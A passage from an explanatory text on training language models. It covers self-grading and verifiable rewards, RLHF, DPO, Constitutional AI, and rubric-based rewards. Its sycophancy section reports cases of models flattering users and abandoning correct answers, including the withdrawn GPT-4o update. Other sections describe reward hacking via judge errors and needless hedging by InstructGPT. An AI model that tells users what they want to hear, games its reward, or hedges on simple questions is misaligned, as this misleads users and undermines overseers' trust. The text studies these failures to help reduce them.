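| Before training | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| After one round, on puzzles with 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| After a second round, on puzzles with 4–5 people | 44.8% | 53.3% |

The gap widened in the second round. Using self-grading in the first round and true labels in the second also reached 53.3%, so in this case labels were needed only for the harder puzzles.

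The gains also depended on model size. The 1B model barely improved when trained using its own verdicts, from 7.8% to 8.4%, and its feedback often led it to change correct solutions into wrong ones. The 12B model rose from 47.5% to 52.8% when it also wrote feedback and revised its solutions, nearly matching the 53.6% from one round with true labels. More rounds with labels might have reopened the gap, as they did for the 4B model.

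Qi and colleagues also tried general mathematics questions, where the 4B model gained only 1.6 points on one standard test and 2.9 on another. Flawed solutions to open-ended problems can look plausible, which may have made them harder for the model to reject. Single-attempt accuracy improved while the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed about the same, which is consistent with the sharpening account.

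Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, a May 2026 paper, report larger gains from stricter self-grading. Qwen3 models wrote eight solutions to each question and put each solution through three checks. They tried to reconstruct the question from the solution, examined its facts and logic, and judged whether it was correct. Each check ran five times, and the model trained only on solutions that passed all 15. The average gains on two held-out tests per subject, in percentage points, were:

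| Model | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The paper's abstract gives a gain of 16.7 points in mathematics for the 4B model, but that is the sum of the gains on the two tests.

The filter seems to matter. Training on unfiltered solutions made the 4B model worse at code, and filtering with a single question about correctness, repeated five times, gave a gain of 4.9 points in mathematics instead of 8.4. Requiring 15 passes can make a weak judge strict. If each check passed 80% of flawed solutions and 98% of sound ones, and the errors were independent, 4% of flawed solutions and 74% of sound ones would pass all 15. But a model's errors about its own work are unlikely to be independent, so the real filter is probably less effective.

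Running the same checks on every new question, without training, gave similar gains in mathematics but took up to 168 model calls per question instead of one. Lee and Liang did not train a version with true labels, so their results don't show whether strict self-grading closes the gap that Qi and colleagues found. They also used labelled tests to choose which version of each model to keep, whereas a builder with no labels would have to guess when to stop training.

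### Does training add ability?

The sharpening account is about training without labels, but some researchers believe training with verifiable rewards also mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. To test this, they give each model k attempts at a problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The share of problems solved is called pass@k, so pass@1 is the share solved in a single attempt.

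Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better with few attempts, but that their base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32B base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) reproduced the pattern on school mathematics problems, where the base model had edged ahead of the version trained with GRPO by 64 attempts:

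| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained with GRPO | Trained with more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.8% | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| 32 | 82.0% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 128 | 91.4% | 88.4% | 92.9% |

Given many attempts at each problem, a trained model can solve fewer problems than its base model if training improves it on some problems but stops it from trying approaches that occasionally solved others. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem half the time and a hard one 5% of the time, while its trained version solves the easy one 95% of the time and never solves the hard one. Training has raised the average success rate on a single attempt from 27.5% to 47.5%. But in 64 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve the easy one and has a 96% chance of solving the hard one.

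A model given many attempts may guess some answers correctly, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern also appeared in code, where passing all the tests by guessing is very hard. But *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that training still helped at 128 attempts, by about 5% on one set of programming problems and 1.2% on AIME 2025. Its training started from a model already fine-tuned on worked reasoning, which may partly explain the difference.

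Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is also a generous standard for saying that a model already has an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can therefore let the model solve new problems, and whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

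*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it gradually lost the ability to solve others, so the total number solved could fall despite these gains. Updates using only problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, above the base model's on difficult tests. Updates using problems with more successes could lower it.

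*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a study of formal theorem proving, calculates how training changes a model's chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts. If training makes every correct solution 20% more likely, a problem with a 50% success rate per attempt gains nothing noticeable, because the model was already almost certain to solve it. A problem with a 1% success rate goes from a 47% chance of being solved to 54%. A builder whose loop includes a proof checker and many attempts should therefore favour rare successes in training. For someone who will read only one answer, the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) matters more.

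A builder can check for losses by listing the problems that the base model solved and the trained model did not. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends this check because pass@1 can improve despite such losses, although the paper's evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics tests.

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, located much of the gain in a small number of words. They generated text with Qwen3-4B-Base and compared its preferred next token (a word or part of a word) with that of a version trained with GRPO. Where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's choice. The results on 120 AIME problems were:

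| Method | pass@1 | Share of the training gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Trained model's choice where the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The base model wrote 96% of the text, but the few choices it did not make redirected everything that followed and nearly doubled the length of the responses. Its share of the text is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that it already had the ability. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's preferred token at the same positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so the base model did not make the right choices by itself. They also tried sharpening the base model without training, by sampling responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. This added 2.4 points on an easier test, where training added 13.3,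 and gave no consistent gain on AIME. The sampler often failed to reach an answer within the length limit, so a longer limit might have helped.

The mixture of the two models also kept more variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. The mixture has to run both models at every step, so it is more useful for studying training than for everyday use.

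These results suggest that training with verifiable rewards mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, and that this can expand the range of problems it solves if training doesn't eliminate rare solutions. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and relatively short training runs. Yue and colleagues expected that longer training, and practice over many turns in an environment, might add more. They also found that a model can acquire new reasoning patterns from a stronger model's solutions, but this requires access to a stronger model.

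### Random and wrong rewards

Some of the reported gains had little to do with the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on a standard test by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding attempts at random raised it by 21.4. The same rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse.

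Shao and colleagues found that Qwen often reasons by writing code, even when it cannot run the code, and that it is more accurate when it reasons this way. Training made this habit more common even when the rewards were random. They attribute this to the clipping in GRPO, which treats likely and unlikely text differently and so tends to reinforce what the model already does. The effect of forcing a model to begin with "Alright" also shows that changing its style can raise scores without teaching it any mathematics.

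Another explanation, from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen questions from the same test before. Given the first 60% of a question, it could complete the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

Random rewards are therefore useful as a control, though not as a way to train. A builder who claims that a new reward works should show that it beats a random one on more than one family of models and on questions written after the models were trained.

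### Problems that the model writes itself

A model can run out of useful questions to train on, as well as answers. In self-play, it writes its own problems and then tries to solve them. Absolute Zero has a model propose small programming tasks, and a program runs the code to confirm that each task is valid and to check the solutions. People supply this program but no questions or answers.

The proposer needs a reward that discourages trivial and impossible problems, since the solver learns nothing from either. In Absolute Zero, the reward is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise one minus the solver's success rate. For example, a problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75.

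Skill at self-written code puzzles may not carry over to other work. Qi and colleagues found that a 7B Absolute Zero model scored 32.8% on hard competition mathematics and 5.1% on the islander puzzles, while the ordinary assistant version of the same Qwen model scored 49.7% and 18.1%. Absolute Zero began from the base model, without the company's later training, so the comparison was not controlled.

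Self-play is less reliable when no program can check the answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained one copy of a model to write hard mathematics problems and another to solve them, with a majority vote as the answer key. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of majority-vote answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, so the solver learned from more wrong labels.

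When a model plays both sides, it can also learn to agree with itself. Abbasloo and Cheng trained a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, rule on whether the argument was right and then answer again. If the opposing side simply concedes, the exercise is no different from answering once. They took several precautions:

- The opposing side never sees the correct answer, so it cannot tell when conceding would be safe.
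- It earns no reward, so training gives it no reason to soften its arguments.
- Training uses only questions that the original model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.
- The penalty for abandoning a right answer equals the penalty for rejecting a valid challenge, so neither stubbornness nor surrender pays.

Models trained this way gave up fewer of their correct answers when challenged than models given ordinary training for accuracy. The share they gave up was lower by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36 for Gemma-2 9B. The challengers were leading models that had played no part in training. But the loop still depended on an answer key to score both the answers and the rulings.

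### Training on model output for many generations

Models can also fail in a different way when each one learns from text written by the one before, with no check on quality. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of differently coloured jackrabbits.

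When each model learns only from the previous model's texts, rare material disappears first. Suppose 1% of a model's texts mention a rare disease and its successor trains on 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of those 100 mentions the disease, and then no later model can recover it. Small errors also build up, because each model trains on its predecessor's mistakes.

The main reply is that few builders would throw away their original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in every round, the models degraded only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the earlier data and added each generation's output to it. They proved that, for a simple linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replaces the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round value if the data accumulates.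 Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast. The drawback is that the training set grows every round.

Checking each attempt also adds information from outside the model, because the answer key or test program filters out errors that the next model would otherwise copy. But it does not keep the attempts varied, since a hundred copies of one correct solution would all pass. Among 16 responses to the same AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 15.6 different openings from the base model and 3.2 from the model trained with GRPO.

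## Turning human preferences into a reward

Training on graded attempts works best when a program can grade them, but most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord has to return my deposit within a week, right?", and the local law allows 30 days. A good reply corrects the mistake, explains what the tenant can do next and is easy to read. No simple program can score all of that, but a person can read two replies and choose the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such choices to fit a reward model, then trains the generator to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

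### Why raters compare answers

Raters can compare two outputs without a shared scale, which they would need if they marked each output out of ten. One rater's 7 may be another's 5, and the same rater may become stricter over an afternoon. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to watch pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games and pick the better one. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

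Comparisons can also help when the scores contain no human error. Christiano and colleagues tested this with labels that a program calculated from each task's true score. On the robot tasks, a reward model learned much better from comparisons than from scores, probably because the scores varied widely in size. On Atari games, neither type of label was consistently better.

People can also compare results they couldn't produce. Someone who can't program a backflip can still recognise one. But a comparison contains very little information. If a rater prefers the second reply to the tenant, the choice doesn't show whether the reason was the correct deadline, the friendlier tone or the shorter paragraphs.

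### Fitting the reward model

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on example answers so that it can follow instructions.
2. Sample two or more answers to each of many requests.
3. Have raters choose the better answer or rank them all.
4. Fit a reward model to the raters' choices.
5. Train the generator to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as.

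Builders can then collect comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat the last three steps. The reward model is usually a language model that reads a request and an answer, with its last layer changed to return one number, r.

To connect these numbers with the raters' choices, most builders use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

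P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reply that corrects the tenant has a reward of 2.5 and the reply that agrees has 1.5, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that raters will prefer the correction 1/(1 + 0.368) = 73% of the time. A larger difference gives a more confident prediction:

| Reward difference | Predicted share of raters who prefer the higher-scoring answer |
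|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison, it minimises

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31, so training adjusts the model more when it ranks a pair wrongly.

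This formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every reply to the tenant would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 2.5 means nothing by itself. The differences measure how reliably raters choose one answer over another, which may not match how much better that answer is. If nearly every rater notices a spelling mistake and only one in ten notices a wrong legal deadline, the spelling mistake can lower the reward more.

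Raters also make careless errors, even when one option is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability that a rater picks the higher-reward option therefore never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in reward.

### The drift penalty

Once the reward model is ready, the generator trains to maximise

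E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where x is a request, y is an answer drawn from the generator π, and π_ref is the starting model. The first term is the average reward. The second grows as the generator's answers become less typical of the starting model, and β sets how much that costs. If the generator now writes a certain reply 20 times as often as before, the logarithm is 3.0. With β = 0.1, this takes 0.3 off the reward for that reply.

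The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on comparisons of particular kinds of answers, so its scores are less trustworthy for very different text. A generator trained hard to raise those scores can produce bad answers that score well, a problem called over-optimisation. The penalty also helps keep the generator from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

The smaller β is, the more training amplifies the raters' preferences, so a moderate preference can lead the model to write one reply almost every time. Suppose the starting model writes only two replies, equally often, and raters prefer one of them 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The generator that maximises the objective writes the preferred reply 73% of the time when β = 1, 88% when β = 0.5 and 98% when β = 0.25.

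### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and asked them to compare clips lasting one to two seconds. Each comparison took three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true score. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each and gave more mixed results. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no existing score, using 900 of their own comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

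They also found that people should keep comparing clips throughout training. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The early clips had not trained the reward model to judge this behaviour.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a large OpenAI language model, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers to requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers. The reward model was trained on rankings for 33,000 requests. For each request, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, so the full set contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

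Contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed on 77.3%. Choosing at random would give 50%. Reward models trained on the choices of some groups of contractors predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and other contractors' choices 69.6%. A reward model therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

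People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. The new group of contractors showed similar preferences. Training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so much of the gain probably came from making its existing knowledge easier to use.

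### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is complicated and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the generator on the comparisons directly. They started from the exact solution to the objective above, which has the same form as the one for sharpening:

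π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the equation gives the reward in terms of the trained model:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. If y_w is the answer the rater chose, y_l is the one the rater rejected, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), the loss becomes

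loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Before training, the generator is identical to the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the formula predicts a 50% preference for each reply. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the reply that corrects the tenant and halves the probability of the one that agrees. With β = 0.5, the difference is 0.5 × (log 2 − log ½) = 0.69, and the predicted preference for the correction rises to 67%. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on the next update, and without this weighting the model could degenerate.

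In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that the method matched or beat standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula and the same raters' choices, so any bias in those choices passes directly into the generator. In its basic form, it also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which may not cover the answers the generator begins to write.

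### Written feedback

Raters can explain what is wrong with an answer instead of only choosing between two. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had a model write several revisions of each answer based on a person's comment, then fine-tuned a model on the best revision. For the tenant, the comment might be "Friendly, but the deadline is 30 days, not a week." The fine-tuned model doesn't need a comment when it answers later requests.

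The researchers wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts. After fine-tuning on the improved summaries, GPT-3 produced summaries that people preferred to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, a larger study by Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), did not find the same benefit from 100 comments. Even with 5,000 comments, people preferred the model's summaries to human ones only 31.3% of the time. The human summaries were better in this study because the researchers had hired people to write them. The comments also came from many annotators, while in the earlier study the researchers had often written exactly what the new summary should include.

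The 2023 study also checked whether the comments themselves helped:

| Version | Preferred to the original summary | Fixed the most important fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten without a comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Rewritten with a comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Rewritten with a comment, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

The comments helped the model fix the right fault, although simply asking for a rewrite produced much of the improvement in preference. These models often failed to follow a comment. The tests of guided refinement found that newer models fix most of the faults people point out, so the method might work better now.

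Written feedback and comparisons also worked well together. The annotators who wrote the feedback had also chosen between pairs of summaries, and Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices. When the fine-tuned generator wrote 64 summaries and the reward model picked one, people preferred it to the human-written summary 50.8% of the time. This method took far more computation than generating a single summary.

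### Principles instead of raters

People can also write down what they want and have a model compare the answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels of harm. People write a short list of principles, the "constitution". In the first stage, a model uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and the researchers fine-tune it on the new versions. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers according to a principle, and the researchers train a reward model on its choices, as they would on a human rater's.

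One principle might be to prefer the reply that politely corrects a user's mistake. If the builder later decides that replies should also mention free legal advice, they can add a sentence to the list of principles instead of collecting new data. The researchers developed the method partly for this reason. They also wanted a short list that anyone could read, because it is hard to tell what a model will learn from tens of thousands of comparisons. Finally, they wanted the assistant to explain its objections to harmful requests instead of giving evasive answers.

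However, the model that compares the answers has to understand the subject. A principle that favours correcting mistakes doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake and puts the deadline at a week. Builders can combine human and AI comparisons. Anthropic's Claude 2, for example, learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

### One signal among several

Human preferences no longer have to supply the whole reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025, the company's reward signals assess whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model, but OpenAI did not publish them. DeepSeek-AI also combined different kinds of reward when it trained R1, using learned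 reward models only for general requests.

Cost is another reason to rely less on raters, and Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization* that good human comparisons are also becoming scarce. They first used an existing set of comparisons to teach a model with eight billion parameters to turn a rejected answer into a better one. The model then revised its own answers to new requests, and the researchers used the results as new preference pairs. In one variant, they used a rule that treated the fourth answer as the winner and the first as the loser, without anyone comparing them. A version of the model trained further on such pairs, filtered by a rule or a reward model, beat GPT-4o on a standard, automatically judged test when it could revise its answers. But the rule assumes that later answers are better, which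 is often false for a model without this training.

### What the comparisons record

A comparison records which answer a particular person chose, given certain instructions, limited time and what that person knew. Ouyang and colleagues are unusually explicit about this. Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and the researchers wrote their instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. The requests came from OpenAI's customers, many of whom had joined through a waiting list that began with the company's employees. To save money, the researchers collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons, which hides disagreements between people who want different things.

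The instructions people receive can change which answer they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person might have chosen different answers at the two stages. Contractors were also told to reward caution about uncertain claims, and the researchers suspect this is why InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

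The rater's knowledge matters just as much. A rater who doesn't know the law on deposits sees two confident replies, one agreeing with the tenant and one disagreeing. Looking up the deadline would show which is right, but a rater with many comparisons to finish may not do it. If the reply that agrees is warmer and better written, the rater may well choose it.

### Sycophancy

Training a model on human preferences can lead to sycophancy, in which the model tells a user what they want to hear even when the user is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.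 When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had used for training, to see whether raters had encouraged models to agree with users. They used GPT-4 to label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of preference. But any single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by at most about six percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

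In another experiment, crowd workers compared pairs of replies to people with mistaken beliefs, on 266 topics. One reply agreed persuasively, and the other corrected the mistake and explained it. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model for Claude 2 showed a similar pattern, preferring the sycophantic reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. It also preferred sycophantic replies to corrections without an explanation 95% of the time, which may partly reflect a reasonable preference for detail.

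#### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a bias like this grows during training. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its replies. If raters prefer agreement 56% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives agreeing replies a reward advantage of log(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.24/0.1) = 11, so the model then agrees in 74% of its replies. If raters instead prefer the correction 56% of the time, agreement falls to about 2%.

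When training is light, with a large drift penalty, whether the model shifts toward or away from agreement depends on which kind of reply has the higher average reward. That may not be the kind raters choose more often. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower because its reward in the tenth pair is so low. With stronger training, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average.

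Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour sycophancy. For each of many prompts, they generated 64 replies that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsements had the higher average reward. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that optimising against Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' choices at that stage cannot be the only cause.

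#### It depends on who compares, and what

Agreeing with a user is often right, which makes raters' preference for agreement hard to interpret. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a judge model to label both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They examined three sets of human comparisons:

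| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Some of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. The datasets differed most where agreement was harmful. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena records votes by users of a public website, while Community Alignment collected preferences from annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The datasets also contain different conversations, so the raters may not explain the whole difference.

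Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models may become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers. For example, a tenant who believes in a one-week deadline is more likely than a stranger to prefer a reply that confirms it. This possibility is particularly relevant to companies that train on ratings from their own users.

#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

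The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In its longer account, OpenAI explained that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes made at the same time, had weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

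OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. None of them measured it specifically, and the general evaluations looked good. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial relied on much the same kind of approval as the new training signal, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

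OpenAI also said that the model's memory of past conversations could worsen sycophancy in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a related effect in 14 models. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training.

#### Reducing the bias

Builders can correct the reward as well as the data. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for replies that agree with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the example with a reward advantage of 0.24, subtracting 0.24 from the reward for every agreeing reply would keep agreement at 20%. This is difficult because a detector has to recognise both the false belief and the agreement during training, and the generator might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Sharma and colleagues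 tried a simpler correction, adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the reward model read. The answers it then selected were less sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues also see their results as a reason to use explicit rules or oversight by models, as constitutional AI does, to avoid inheriting raters' biases. But written principles can also introduce a bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 desirable values that might lead a judge model to reward agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a three-billion-parameter model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the instructions that emphasised them. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the outcome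 depends on which values the instructions emphasise.

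## Writing rubrics for open-ended tasks

A written principle such as "politely correct the user's mistakes" applies to every request, so it can't list what a good answer to one particular question should contain. A rubric can. It is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one task, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Here is a possible rubric for the tenant who thinks the landlord has a week to return the deposit, with the marks for one reply:

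| Criterion | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| States that the deadline is 30 days, not a week | +5 | Met |
| Tells the tenant to ask for the deposit in writing and to give a forwarding address | +3 | Not met, because the reply omits the address |
| Adds advice that has nothing to do with deposits | −2 | Met, so the fault is present |

### From marks to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study from the data company Scale AI, turn the marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

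R = ( Σ₊ w_k g_k + Σ₋ |w_k| (1 − g_k) ) / Σ |w_k|

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. The first sum covers the criteria with positive weights and the second covers those with negative weights, so an answer earns points by avoiding a fault. The reply to the tenant scores (5 + 0 + 0)/(5 + 3 + 2) = 0.5. An empty reply would score 0.2, because it contains no irrelevant advice.

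Now suppose the judge sees that the reply mentions writing to the landlord but overlooks the missing address, and so credits the second criterion. The score rises from 0.5 to 8/10 = 0.8. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If three other replies score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the group's average is 0.6 without the mistake and 0.675 with it. The mistake moves the reply from below average to above it, so training makes the reply more likely when it should make it less likely. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found such reversals when they corrected single credits in recorded training groups.

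### HealthBench

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation. Some criteria reward content, such as advice to see a doctor, and others penalise faults, such as listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. HealthBench subtracts the penalties from the points earned and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, so the reply to the tenant would score (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375.

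Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases that two or more of them had marked. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. In HealthBench's own analysis, agreement was 55–75%, both between physicians and between a model and a physician. HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against the physicians' marks on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

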